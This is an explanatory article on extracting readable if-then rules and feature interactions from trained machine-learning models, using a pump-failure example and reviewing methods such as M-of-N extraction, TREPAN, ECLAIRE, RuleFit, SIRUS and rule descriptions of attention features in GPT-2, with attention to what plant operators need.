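# Extracted Rules and Feature Interactions: What Operators Can Read and Act On

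## What are extracted rules, and who has to read them?

Rule extraction methods describe the behaviour of a trained machine-learning model as if-then statements that a person can read. For example, a model that predicts machine failures stores what it has learned from past data as numbers. An extracted rule might state that if the temperature is above one value and the pressure is below another, the model predicts a failure. Interaction analysis, a related line of work, identifies which inputs a model uses jointly, so that the effect of one depends on the value of another. Both are for people who have to act on a model's output but did not build the model.

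El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) reviewed 89 papers in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* and date the first rule-extraction method to 1988. Many more followed in the 1990s. Interest then declined, but it has returned as worries about opaque models have grown. Most of the methods they found suit shallow networks, which have few layers, better than the deep networks now in use.

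### Why a model's weights do not help its user

A neural network consists of units in layers. Each unit takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results to a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function $\sigma$:

$$y_i = \sigma\Big(\sum_j c_{ji}\,y_j + b_i\Big)$$

Here the $y_j$ are the incoming numbers, the $c_{ji}$ are the weights and $b_i$ is the bias. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's predictions fit the data. A tiny network with two inputs, ten units in the middle and one output has 41 weights and biases, and none of them is a temperature limit. A weight of −0.73 between the fourth middle unit and the output has no meaning by itself, because its effect depends on the value of that unit, which depends on other weights and on the current readings.

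Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, notes that even with a rather small network, people can often only look at the network's answer for one case at a time and can't see the broader pattern. Other kinds of models have similar problems. Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues (2021), in *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* (XAI is short for explainable artificial intelligence), count random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees, among the models that give a result but almost no insight into how they reached it.

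### Rules, rule sets, rule lists and trees

Suppose a model predicts the risk that a cooling pump in a chemical plant will trip, meaning shut down automatically. The model has two features, or inputs: the temperature of the pump's bearing, which counts as high above 80 °C, and its vibration, which counts as high above 7 mm/s. To keep the arithmetic simple, the prediction depends only on whether each feature is high.

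| Predicted risk of a trip | Vibration not high | Vibration high |
|---|---|---|
| **Temperature not high** | 5% | 10% |
| **Temperature high** | 15% | 60% |

A condition is one test on a feature, such as "temperature above 80 °C". A rule joins one or more conditions to an output. A rule set is a collection of rules in no fixed order, usually with a default output for the cases that no rule covers. For the pump it could read:

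- If temperature is above 80 °C and vibration is above 7 mm/s, the risk is 60%.
- If temperature is above 80 °C and vibration is 7 mm/s or lower, the risk is 15%.
- If temperature is 80 °C or lower and vibration is above 7 mm/s, the risk is 10%.
- Default: the risk is 5%.

No two of these rules can apply at once, so their order doesn't matter. Many rule sets have overlapping rules, and then the designer has to decide which one takes precedence. If the plant needs only an alarm at a predicted risk of 50% or more, the set reduces to one rule, which raises the alarm when both readings are high, and a default of no alarm.

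A rule list works from the top down, and each rule applies only if all the earlier ones failed. That makes it shorter:

1. If temperature is above 80 °C and vibration is above 7 mm/s, the risk is 60%.
2. Otherwise, if temperature is above 80 °C, the risk is 15%.
3. Otherwise, if vibration is above 7 mm/s, the risk is 10%.
4. Otherwise, the risk is 5%.

The saving makes a line easy to misread on its own. Someone who reads only line 2 will think a hot pump has a 15% risk, but a hot pump that also vibrates has a 60% risk. Each line in a rule list applies only when none of the lines above it does, so the reader of a thirty-line list has to keep track of many unstated conditions.

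A decision tree arranges the same tests as branching questions. The pump's tree first tests whether the temperature is high, then on each branch whether the vibration is high, and ends in four leaves with the four risks. Each path from the top to a leaf is a rule, and Duch's overview *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* describes how C4.5, a widely used tree-building program, turns its trees into rules this way. Trees and rules are therefore closely related, but every path in a tree must start with the same test, even where that test is irrelevant.

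Conditions come in other forms too. El Mekkaoui and colleagues list M-of-N rules, which hold when at least, exactly or at most M of their N conditions are true. With oil pressure as a third reading, "alarm if at least two of the three readings are abnormal" would replace three ordinary rules of two conditions each. Fuzzy rules use words such as "high" without a sharp limit. Oblique rules test weighted sums, as in "half the temperature plus four times the vibration is above 70". They can make a tree smaller, but Duch regards them as less comprehensible. In this example, the control panel has gauges for temperature and vibration but none for the weighted sum.

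Sharp limits can also separate nearly identical readings. Most extraction methods work with discrete inputs and outputs, according to El Mekkaoui and colleagues, so continuous readings must first be divided into ranges. With a limit at 80 °C, bearings at 79.9 °C and 80.1 °C fall under different rules, even if a model would treat them similarly.

### Global and local explanations

The pump's rule set is a global explanation because it describes what the model does for every possible reading. A local explanation covers a single decision. If the bearing is at 84 °C and the vibration is 8 mm/s, the local explanation is only the rule that applies: "60%, because temperature is above 80 °C and vibration is above 7 mm/s".

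If a model has only two features, a person can have both the global rule set and the local rule for a single alarm. With two hundred features, the global rule set may run to many pages, while the rule for one alarm still fits on a line. But a local rule doesn't show what the model will do an hour later, when the readings no longer meet the rule's conditions.

In most rule extraction, the global rule set is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the trained one. The trained model still makes the predictions, and the surrogate is used to explain them. Somebody has to check separately whether it explains them properly.

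### How to judge extracted rules

The standard criteria for judging the quality of extracted rules are accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. They come from *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995). Later authors add coverage, which El Mekkaoui and colleagues call completeness.

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the rules correctly predict whether the pump trips. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the rules give the same answer as the model. People easily confuse the two, but one can rise while the other falls. If the temperature sensor drifts and the model starts to raise false alarms, a rule set with perfect fidelity will reproduce every one of them, as an explanation of the model should, but it will be a poor guide to the pump. A rule set that corrected the model's mistakes would be more accurate but less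 faithful, and an operator who used it to understand an alarm would get the wrong reason.

A rule's coverage is the share of cases to which it applies. Its precision is the share of those cases in which the model gives the output stated in the rule.

Some invented numbers show how far apart the criteria can lie. Out of 1,000 readings of the pump, let both values be high in 20, only the temperature in 80, only the vibration in 100, and neither in 800. The model raises an alarm at a risk of 50% or more, so it raises 20. Suppose also that its four risk figures are correct, which makes 74 trips in all. Here are three surrogates for the alarm:

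| Surrogate | Conditions | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm if both readings are high | 2 | 100% | 93.0% |
| Alarm if temperature is high | 1 | 92% | 87.4% |
| Never alarm | 0 | 98% | 92.6% |

The temperature rule has a fidelity of 92% but a precision of only 20%, because the model raises an alarm in just 20 of the 100 readings the rule covers. The surrogate that never raises an alarm has even higher fidelity, although it is useless. Alarms are rare, so fidelity mostly measures agreement on readings where the model raises no alarm. A fidelity figure therefore means little without knowing how often the model gives its most common output, and agreement on alarms matters far more to an operator than overall fidelity.

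Consistency means that the rules give the same predictions after the network is retrained. An operator who has memorized the rules has good reason to care about this. Wurm uses the word in a second sense, calling a set of rules consistent when the rules do not contradict each other.

Comprehensibility is the hardest of these criteria to measure. Researchers usually measure it by size, as the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. Size is convenient because a computer can count it, but it is at best a stand-in for whether a person has understood the rules. The pump's rule list scores better than its rule set because it has four conditions rather than six, although the list is easier to misread.

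Wurm describes an ideal rule set as one that is always correct about the network, covers every input, contains only a few short rules, and can be extracted efficiently. Wurm also defines a rule more strictly than is usual in practice. A rule has the form $\varphi(x) \Rightarrow \psi(N(x))$, where $\varphi$ is a condition on the input $x$ and $\psi$ a condition on the network's output $N(x)$, and a single counterexample makes it false. Wurm proves that checking such rules is co-NP-complete for networks built from one of the most common types of unit. A counterexample is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can quickly rule out counterexamples for every network. In practice, people therefore measure fidelity on a sample of cases, which doesn't show what the model does on other inputs. The sample is most likely to miss rare combinations of readings, which are often the ones that matter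 in an emergency.

### Who operators are

An operator is a person who runs a process or acts on a model's output at work, usually without training in machine learning. The clearest example is the staff of a plant's control room. Other examples are a ship's officer who receives a suggested course change, an air traffic controller warned that two aircraft may come too close, a clinician with a risk score for a patient, and a security analyst with a queue of alerts.

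Kotriwala and colleagues, most of whom work at the automation company ABB, describe the operator's position in most detail for the control room. They study the process industry, which turns raw materials into products such as chemicals, paper, cement or food. Operators may follow several hundred signals from a plant's automation system across several screens. The plant largely runs itself while production is steady, but it gives operators very little support during start-ups, shutdowns and upsets. Operators are therefore busiest when they most need to know why a model has raised an alarm.

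When something goes wrong, operators must respond quickly to keep the plant safe, while process and automation engineers mostly deal with slower problems of quality and efficiency. The engineers have strong theoretical training, but what operators know depends heavily on their experience in that particular plant, so a newcomer and a veteran at the same desk may need different explanations. For the pump, a maintenance engineer wants a forecast early enough to plan a repair and can judge whether it is right, whereas the operator wants to know whether the pump will last the shift.

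Operators also bear responsibility, because in most industrial uses the model highlights something or recommends an action, and a person decides. Kotriwala and colleagues argue that an explanation must therefore help the operator check whether the output is correct and choose what to do about it, often under time pressure. The pump rule helps with checking because it names two readings that the operator can compare with the gauges, and an experienced operator may know that one of the sensors has been unreliable since the last overhaul. It helps less with choosing what to do, because it describes the model and contains no instructions for the pump. The operator still has to decide whether to switch to a standby pump, reduce the load or send someone to look.

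Operators can also stop using a system they do not trust. Kotriwala and colleagues cite a known problem with model-predictive control, in which a controller calculates its next moves from a model of the process. Operators lose confidence in it and switch it off. Kotriwala and colleagues expect the same to happen with unexplained machine-learning models. They draw on experience in industrial projects and offer their main claims as theses that still need testing. Their account seems plausible for control rooms, but it is less certain how well it applies to other operators. Clinicians have years of theoretical training and sometimes a whole day to decide, and security analysts may know a fair amount about machine learning.

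Among developers, a data scientist uses an explanation to see how the model works inside, and a data engineer uses it to find biases in the training data. Both can spend an afternoon studying a set of two hundred rules and search it with software. An auditor has to establish whether the model meets a standard across all the cases it will handle, so a global rule set with high fidelity is very useful to an auditor, and the explanation of one alarm is not. An operator responding to an alarm usually needs the explanation of that alarm and may have no use for the global rule set, so Kotriwala and colleagues put local explanations first for operators.

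The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, treats the operator's understanding as a requirement for "high-risk" systems. *Article 13* requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a system be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop the system. *Article 26* requires deployers to give this task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of these articles prescribes rules or any other form of explanation, or sets a minimum fidelity. The duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety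 components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the product-safety laws in Annex I. They might not apply to the pump model at all. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, whose examples rest on draft guidelines, places a predictive-maintenance tool for gas pipelines outside the high-risk class because the pipeline's safety systems work independently of it.

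## How are rules extracted from a trained model?

Extraction methods can use a trained network's internal units and weights, its outputs, or both. Decompositional methods write rules for when individual units switch on, then combine these into rules about the features. Closed-box methods, which the literature calls pedagogical, ignore the units and weights. They run the network on many cases, record the outputs, and learn a tree or a rule set from the record. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle introduced the terms "decompositional" and "pedagogical" in their 1995 survey, along with "eclectic" for methods that mix the two.

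For the pump model, a decompositional method would have to work out what each middle unit responds to. A closed-box method would run the model on thousands of pairs of temperature and vibration readings and find where the alarms start. A plant that buys its model from a supplier may not have access to the weights, in which case it can only use a closed-box method.

### Reading M-of-N rules off the weights

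Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, used a decompositional method to extract M-of-N rules, which require at least M of N conditions to hold. A unit adds up the weights of its active inputs and switches on when the sum passes a threshold. The obvious approach, which they call SUBSET, is to find every subset of inputs whose weights add up to more than the threshold and write each one down as a rule. This is impractical for large units, because a unit with 50 inputs has about $10^{15}$ subsets. Shortcuts make the search feasible, but the rules tend to be repetitive and hard to interpret.

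Their own method starts from the idea that many inputs to a unit are interchangeable. Their worked example is a unit Z with seven on-off inputs, A to G, and a threshold of 10.9. Three inputs (A, C and F) have weights near 6, and the other four have weights near 1. The steps are:

1. Group the weights of similar size. Merging stops when no two groups are closer than 0.25.
2. Give every weight in a group the group's average, here 6.1 for A, C and F and 1.1 for the others.
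3. Drop the groups that cannot affect whether the unit switches on. The four small weights add up to 4.4. With one large input active the total is at most 10.5, still below 10.9, and with two large inputs active it is at least 12.2 without any help. The small weights never matter, so they go.
4. Freeze the remaining weights and retrain the thresholds, because the method treats units as fully on or fully off and the thresholds have to fit that assumption.
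5. Write the unit as a rule: if 6.1 times the number of true inputs among A, C and F exceeds 10.9, then Z.
6. Remove the arithmetic where possible: if at least 2 of {A, C, F} are true, then Z.

SUBSET would need three rules for the same unit (A and C, A and F, C and F). Step 3 is usually less tidy than in this example. When arithmetic alone doesn't determine which groups to drop, the method goes through the training examples and drops any group that no example needs for a correct classification.

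The method assumes that units are almost always fully on or fully off, and that training does not change what a unit stands for. Towell and Shavlik say that randomly configured networks violate these assumptions. The middle units of such a network start with random weights, so they have no particular meaning for training to preserve. Towell and Shavlik instead build the network from expert rules, using a program named KBANN. Each concept in the rules becomes a unit, each dependency becomes a large weight, and small weights elsewhere allow training to correct the experts' rules. If the plant's engineers had written a rule for "bearing wear", the network would contain a bearing-wear unit, and the rule extracted for that unit would have a name that people in the plant recognize.

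They tested the method on two problems from molecular biology: recognizing promoters (the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins) and finding splice junctions (the borders between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out). The experts' original rules correctly classified 50% of the promoter examples and 61% of the splice-junction examples. On new examples, the M-of-N rules made no more errors than the trained networks they came from, while the SUBSET rules made significantly more.

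Surprisingly, the extracted rules are as accurate as the network they simplify. Towell and Shavlik suspect that extraction removes some overfitting, meaning details the network learned from its training examples that don't hold in general. In earlier tests the rules were more accurate than the networks, and this advantage faded once they trained the networks in a way that reduced overfitting. But they measured accuracy and not fidelity, so it is unclear how well the rules explain the network.

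For promoters, nine rules replaced a network with 3,000 links, but four of the nine still contain weighted sums that step 6 could not remove. Towell and Shavlik themselves call the result "somewhat murky".

### TREPAN: growing a tree from queries

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* removed the need for a specially built or trained network. Their program, TREPAN, builds a decision tree to represent the trained model. Because TREPAN treats the model as a closed box, it would work just as well on one that isn't a network.

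TREPAN also solves a problem that ordinary tree-building programs have. Every split divides the training cases, so the splits near the bottom of a tree may depend on a handful of them. TREPAN can generate as many new cases as it needs and use the network to label them. It works like this:

1. Run the network on the training cases and replace the true answers with the network's outputs. The tree starts as a single leaf that holds all the cases.
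2. Pick the leaf where a split could do most for fidelity. The score of a leaf $n$ is $f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$, where reach is the estimated share of all cases that end up in the leaf.
3. If the leaf holds too few cases, generate more. TREPAN draws a random value for each feature from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the conditions on the path to the leaf, and labels the new case with the network. Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 cases for every split.
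4. Find the single condition that best separates the outputs, then try to improve it by turning it into an M-of-N condition. At each attempt the program adds one condition and either leaves M alone or raises it by one.
5. Check each new branch. If TREPAN can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the cases in a branch get the same output, the branch stays a leaf. Otherwise it joins the queue for splitting.
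6. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty or the tree reaches its size limit, which was 15 internal nodes (points where the tree splits) in the experiments.

In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 pump readings have a high temperature, and 20 of those also have a high vibration. If the tree has split on temperature, the cool leaf has a reach of 0.9, but the model never raises an alarm there, so the leaf's fidelity is 1 and its score is 0. The hot leaf has a reach of 0.1. Its best single answer is "no alarm", which agrees with the model in 80 of 100 readings, so its fidelity is 0.8 and its score is 0.1 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.02. TREPAN therefore works on the hot leaf, generates 900 more hot readings to add to the 100 real ones, and finds the vibration limit.

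The score gives rare branches low priority, which is a drawback for operators because in a plant these branches include the emergencies. A branch that one reading in 10,000 reaches can never score above 0.0001, even if the tree gets every case in it wrong, so with a limit of 15 nodes TREPAN may well stop before it gets there. The generated cases are also a little suspect, because TREPAN draws each feature separately and can produce combinations that never occur, such as strong vibration in a stationary pump. The network's outputs for these cases still influence the tree.

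Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets: heart disease (13 features, 303 cases), promoters (57 features, 468 cases), regions of DNA that code for proteins (64 features, 20,000 cases) and votes in the US Congress (15 features, 435 cases). They compared it with C4.5, which learned its trees directly from the data.

| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Internal nodes, C4.5 | Internal nodes, TREPAN |
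|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four datasets, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. So it can help to train a network first and extract the tree from it when someone wants a readable tree that predicts well. The trees are less consistent as explanations of the network. On promoters, the tree disagreed with the network in one case out of seven.

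The node counts make the trees look simpler than they are, because one M-of-N node can contain several conditions. Craven and Shavlik also counted the conditions. On protein coding, TREPAN still used far fewer, 36 against 155, but on promoters it used about 24 against C4.5's 11. They conclude that TREPAN's trees are as comprehensible as ordinary ones. That may be right, but they relied on counts and did not ask anyone to read a tree.

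### ECLAIRE: rules from every hidden layer

The networks in these experiments had at most one hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the output). Modern networks have many, and decompositional methods have struggled with them. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, found only two earlier decompositional methods that work on any deep network, DeepRED and REM-D. Both start at the output and work backwards, replacing each condition on a unit with rules about the layer before it. If a rule has two conditions and each takes ten rules to describe, a hundred rules replace the original one, and the number multiplies again at the next layer.

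Their own method, ECLAIRE, goes from each hidden layer straight to the inputs:

1. Run the network on the training cases and record its outputs, along with the value of every unit in every hidden layer.
2. For each hidden layer, use a tree-building program (C5.0, the successor to C4.5) to learn rules that predict the network's output from that layer's values.
3. Take each of these rules and mark every training case according to whether the rule's whole if-part is true for it.
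4. Run C5.0 again to learn when the if-part is true, this time from the features. Every resulting rule that ends in "true" goes into the final rule set, with the output of the rule it replaces.
5. To classify a new case, let all the rules that apply to it vote. If none applies, use a default.

For the pump, the second hidden layer might give the rule "if unit 3 is above 0.4 and unit 7 is at most −0.1, alarm". Step 3 marks the readings for which both parts hold, and step 4 might find that these are the readings with a temperature above 81 °C and a vibration above 6.8 mm/s. The first hidden layer might give almost the same rule, with limits of 79 °C and 7.2 mm/s. Both rules go into the set, because ECLAIRE pools the rules from all layers so that their errors might cancel out in the vote.

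Because ECLAIRE replaces the whole if-part at once, the number of rules adds up instead of multiplying. ECLAIRE's running time grows in proportion to the number of layers and at most with the cube of the number of training cases, while the running time of DeepRED and REM-D grows exponentially.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested it on six tasks. XOR is an artificial task with ten features, where the answer is 1 if exactly one of the first two features is above 0.5. MB-ER and MB-HIST involve classifying breast tumours from the activity of about 1,000 genes. MAGIC and MiniBooNE come from particle physics, and Letters involves recognising capital letters. The last two columns show results for a simple closed-box method, which relabels the training cases with the network's outputs and runs C5.0 on them once.

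| Task | Cases | ECLAIRE: rules | ECLAIRE: conditions per rule | ECLAIRE: fidelity | Closed box: rules | Closed box: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1,000 | 87 | 3.0 | 91.4% | 1 (default only) | 53% |
| MB-ER | 1,980 | 48 | 2.8 | 94.7% | 22 | 93% |
| MB-HIST | 1,695 | 30 | 2.5 | 89.4% | 13 | 89.3% |
| MAGIC | 19,020 | 396 | 3.8 | 87.4% | 58 | 85.4% |
| MiniBooNE | 130,065 | 1,485 | 5.8 | 94.6% | 151 | 94.1% |
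| Letters | 20,000 | 1,219 | 5.4 | 55.7% | 468 | 60.3% |

ECLAIRE improves on other decompositional methods. On MB-ER, REM-D needed an average of 1,573 rules and DeepRED 4,141, both with lower fidelity than ECLAIRE. The case for looking inside the network at all is weaker. On MiniBooNE, ECLAIRE's fidelity is half a percentage point higher than the closed-box method's, but it uses ten times as many rules. An operator would notice the 1,300 extra rules far more than the gain in fidelity.

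The closed-box method fails completely on XOR, as Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had expected. Neither of the two relevant features predicts the answer by itself, so a program that tests one feature at a time cannot detect that they matter. Part of the failure may be due to the settings, however. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran C5.0 with winnowing, which discards seemingly useless features before the tree is built, and here the two relevant features look useless. In *xDNN(ASP)*, Trieu and Son (2026) trained a different tree program directly on data of the same design and reached 84.4% accuracy.

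The fidelity figures also need to be read with care. In MB-HIST, 91.3% of the tumours are of one type, so always naming that type would be more accurate than ECLAIRE's rules, which are right 88.9% of the time. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tried several settings for each method and reported the rule set that did best on the test data, so all the figures are probably a little too high.

On the Letters dataset, which has 26 possible answers, adding the raw features to the layers that ECLAIRE uses and replacing C5.0 with another tree program raised fidelity from 55.7% to 88.8%, but the rule set grew to about 4,800 rules with twelve conditions each. ECLAIRE seems to need less data than it gets. Extracting rules from half of the training cases took about half the time and produced about half as many rules, and fidelity fell by at most half a percentage point.

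Trieu and Son return to working layer by layer, but they keep the hidden units in the extracted rules. Their system turns a network into a logic program, a set of rules in which the conclusion of one can be a condition of another. For a small network that computes XOR from two inputs of 0 or 1, it produced six rules. The output is 0 if a certain unit in the second hidden layer is at most −0.372. That unit is at most −0.372 if a unit in the first hidden layer is at most 0.223 or above 0.746, which happens if both inputs are 0 or both are 1. Otherwise, the output is 1.

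Keeping the units avoids the multiplication, and the program grows only in proportion to the network. But most of its rules describe units that mean nothing to an operator, and Trieu and Son accept that a large program would be hard to inspect by eye. The program is more useful to engineers. In one experiment it showed that few hidden units mattered, and a new network with 10 hidden units instead of 128 was just as accurate.

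In their tests on XOR, the extracted programs were up to 94% accurate. ECLAIRE's accuracy on networks of the same design ranged from about 65% to 99.5%, depending on which fifth of the data they held back for testing. On a harder variant with three relevant features, the extracted programs' accuracy fell to between 81% and 83%, while the networks stayed above 90%. They tested only these two artificial tasks. They also define fidelity by comparing the program's accuracy with the network's, which is a weaker measure than case-by-case agreement because two models that are each right 90% of the time can still disagree on a fifth of cases.

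Some recent work extracts rules for purposes other than human reading. *Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives rules from the shapes of specially designed units so that a model can run on small, cheap chips.

### Rules from tree ensembles

A random forest already consists of rules, because each path from root to leaf in each tree is a rule. A forest of 500 trees with ten leaves each contains 5,000 rules, and 500 of them, one from each tree, contribute to any single prediction. Because there are so many, extracting rules from a forest mostly means choosing which ones to keep, and the main methods choose in quite different ways.

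*inTrees* shortens the rules and puts the best ones in a list. *Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees* (2014) presents it as a general framework for random forests, boosted trees (trees built one after another, each to correct earlier errors) and similar models. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The program collects the paths of the forest's trees as rules, measures each rule's error, coverage and length, and removes redundant conditions. It then repeatedly picks the rule with the lowest error, breaking ties in favor of wide coverage and few conditions. After each pick, it sets aside the cases that rule covers and measures the remaining rules again on the cases that are left. The finished list ends with a default. Because inTrees measures errors against the true outcomes rather than the forest's outputs, the list is not guaranteed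 to agree with the forest.

RuleFit, a method from 2008, keeps rules in no particular order and gives each one a weight. The prediction is a sum:

$$\hat{y} = a_0 + \sum_k a_k\, r_k(x) + \sum_j b_j\, x_j$$

Here $r_k(x)$ is 1 if the case $x$ meets all the conditions of rule $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and the $x_j$ are the features. RuleFit chooses the weights $a_k$ and $b_j$ to minimize the prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of their absolute values. This technique, the LASSO, sets most of the weights to exactly zero, which removes the corresponding rules from the model. A larger penalty leaves fewer rules.

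The pump model fits this form exactly. Its risk is 5%, plus 10 percentage points if the temperature is high, 5 if the vibration is high, and another 40 if both are high. With both readings high, the risk is 60%. The format is compact, but the reader has to find every rule that applies and add up the weights, because "Both high: 40" means that the combination adds 40 points, not that the risk is 40%.

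RuleFit can discard a rule but can't shorten one. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) identifies this limitation in earlier extraction methods in general, and proposes a method that removes and shortens rules at the same time. Most of the rules can then be short, with a few long ones kept where they're needed.

SIRUS keeps the rules that turn up most often. Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2019), in *SIRUS*, designed it because rule sets from RuleFit and similar programs change a great deal when the data change slightly. Their method has four steps:

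1. Grow a large forest, typically with ten times the usual number of trees, in which every limit must be one of about ten fixed values per feature. Without this restriction one tree might split the pump's temperature at 79.8 °C and another at 80.1 °C, and the two would count as different rules.
2. Count how often each path occurs across the trees, including paths that stop partway down, and keep those whose frequency exceeds a threshold.
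3. Remove redundant rules. "Temperature above 80 °C" and "temperature 80 °C or lower" describe the same split, for example, so one of them goes.
4. Predict with the plain average of the rules that are left. Each rule gives one value if its conditions hold and another if they don't.

SIRUS produced seven rules from data on 887 passengers of the *Titanic*. One rule gives a survival rate of 95% for women in first or second class and 25% for everyone else. The model's prediction is the average of all seven rules, so reading one rule alone is misleading. For a woman in first class with an expensive ticket and no parents or children aboard, the rules give 74%, 56%, 95%, 50%, 35%, 64% and 72%, and the prediction is 64%. Bénard and colleagues judge the model by how well it ranks passengers, and it ranks them nearly as well as a random forest. But for this woman's chance of survival, the single rule's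 95% is much closer to the data than the 64% average.

Their industrial example is closer to an operator's work: a semiconductor production line with 590 measurements for each of 1,567 items, of which 104 failed the final test. SIRUS reduced this to six rules on five measurements. In a typical rule, 4% of items fail if measurement 60 is below 5.51, and 17% fail otherwise. Given a random failed item and a random good one, the six rules rank them in the wrong order 30% of the time, compared with 29% for a random forest and 48% for a single decision tree, which is close to guessing. Six rules doing nearly as well as the forest is impressive, although the forest isn't very good here either. Production engineers can use the rules to decide which measurements to investigate first, but the rules are too weak to justify rejecting an item.

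Bénard and colleagues also compared SIRUS with six other methods on 19 public datasets. RuleFit ranked first in accuracy but tied for last in stability, while SIRUS ranked first in stability and tied for second in accuracy. On a set of German credit records, two RuleFit models trained on slightly different parts of the data shared only about a quarter of their rules, while two SIRUS models shared two thirds. Someone who has to memorize the rules will probably prefer SIRUS, even if it is slightly less accurate.

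SIRUS and RuleFit were both designed to make predictions, not to explain an existing model. Mairhöfer and colleagues use them as surrogates by training them on the outputs of the forest they want to explain. Both methods are closed-box because they grow new trees and never use the original ones, whereas inTrees takes its rules from the forest itself.

Mairhöfer and colleagues compared twelve methods on 11 simulated problems and 67 real datasets, and no method was best at everything. inTrees did best overall on the real classification tasks but did poorly in simulations with more than two classes. They also found that a surrogate that uses the same features as the forest doesn't always make similar predictions. In two of the simulations, a single tree picked from the forest as its most typical member matched the forest's use of features best but its predictions worst. A surrogate with high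 fidelity can also rely on different features than the forest does, so an operator who gets the right alarm may still check the wrong gauge.

CRAN, the main repository for software in the statistics language R, removed the inTrees and SIRUS packages in January 2026 because problems with them had gone unresolved, so Mairhöfer and colleagues had to get both from CRAN's archive.

### Rules inside a language model

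A language model's inputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, rather than a short list of gauge readings that a rule's conditions could refer to. Researchers therefore usually begin by looking for internal features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that stand for something recognizable. To find these features, they use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the model's activity as a combination of a few internal features from a list of thousands. To work out what an internal feature means, someone usually reads the passages of text that activate it most and guesses.

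Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, replace the guess with rules. They study GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI published in 2019, and in particular its attention heads, the parts that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Two numbers describe what a head does with a pair of internal features, $k$ at an earlier token and $q$ at the current one:

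$$\text{attention}(q,k) = d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_k \qquad\qquad \text{value}(k) = d_k^\top W_V^\top u$$

The vectors $d_q$ and $d_k$ represent the two internal features, $u$ represents the feature in the head's output that needs explaining, and the matrices $W$ are the head's weights. The attention score determines how strongly the current token draws on the earlier one. The value score determines whether the earlier token raises or lowers the activity of $u$. The method is decompositional because it computes both scores from the weights. The scores produce three types of rule.

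A skip-gram rule applies when both scores are high. In the standard example, "[Canadian city] … speaks → English", the next word is more likely to be "English" if the current word is "speaks" and a Canadian city appears anywhere earlier in the text. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, Friedman and colleagues found a feature that a single rule of this type largely explains. The feature becomes active at "then" if "If" came earlier.

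An absence rule applies when the attention score is high and the value score is negative. "Montreal" followed by "speaks" makes "English" less likely, even though Montreal is a Canadian city. A head has a fixed amount of attention to divide among the tokens, so "Montreal" also takes attention away from any other city in the text. One real feature becomes active at the "com" in a web address, unless "twitter" appears in the text. Someone who reads only the passages that activate it will conclude that it stands for web addresses, because the exception never appears in those passages.

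Counting rules depend on how often something occurs. They can arise when one pattern raises an internal feature's activity and another lowers it, so that the result depends on which pattern is more frequent. Friedman and colleagues found only a few counting rules, including one for a feature that tends to respond more strongly when the word "games" occurs several times.

The method for extracting skip-gram rules takes the 100 internal features with the highest value scores and pairs each with the 100 that have the highest attention scores for it. It ranks the resulting 10,000 pairs, either by the product of the two scores or by how much each pair affects the output on a small sample of text, and keeps the top pairs. It then predicts that the internal feature being described will be active if at least one of these pairs occurs.

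About 100 skip-gram rules per feature can describe most of the internal features well. Later layers need more rules than early ones and still get a worse fit, perhaps because the autoencoder's features are not the right units of description there. The rules also become harder to read. In the first layer, each input feature corresponds to a particular token, so a rule can be written in words. In later layers, the conditions refer to other internal features, which themselves need explaining.

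Skip-gram rules alone don't capture the tokens that suppress an internal feature. Even in the first layer, Friedman and colleagues found absence rules, which describe this suppression, for more than a quarter of the features by one count and more than a third by another. In ordinary text, between 5% and 25% of the passages that match a skip-gram rule also contain the token that suppresses it. To check the suppression, they put copies of that token in front of passages that had activated the feature, and the feature's activity fell further with each copy.

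Friedman and colleagues test whether the rules can distinguish the passages that activate an internal feature most strongly from random passages that don't activate it at all. This test is fairly easy to pass because a random sample will seldom include near misses, such as a web address in a text that mentions Twitter. They acknowledge that this hides rules that apply too often.

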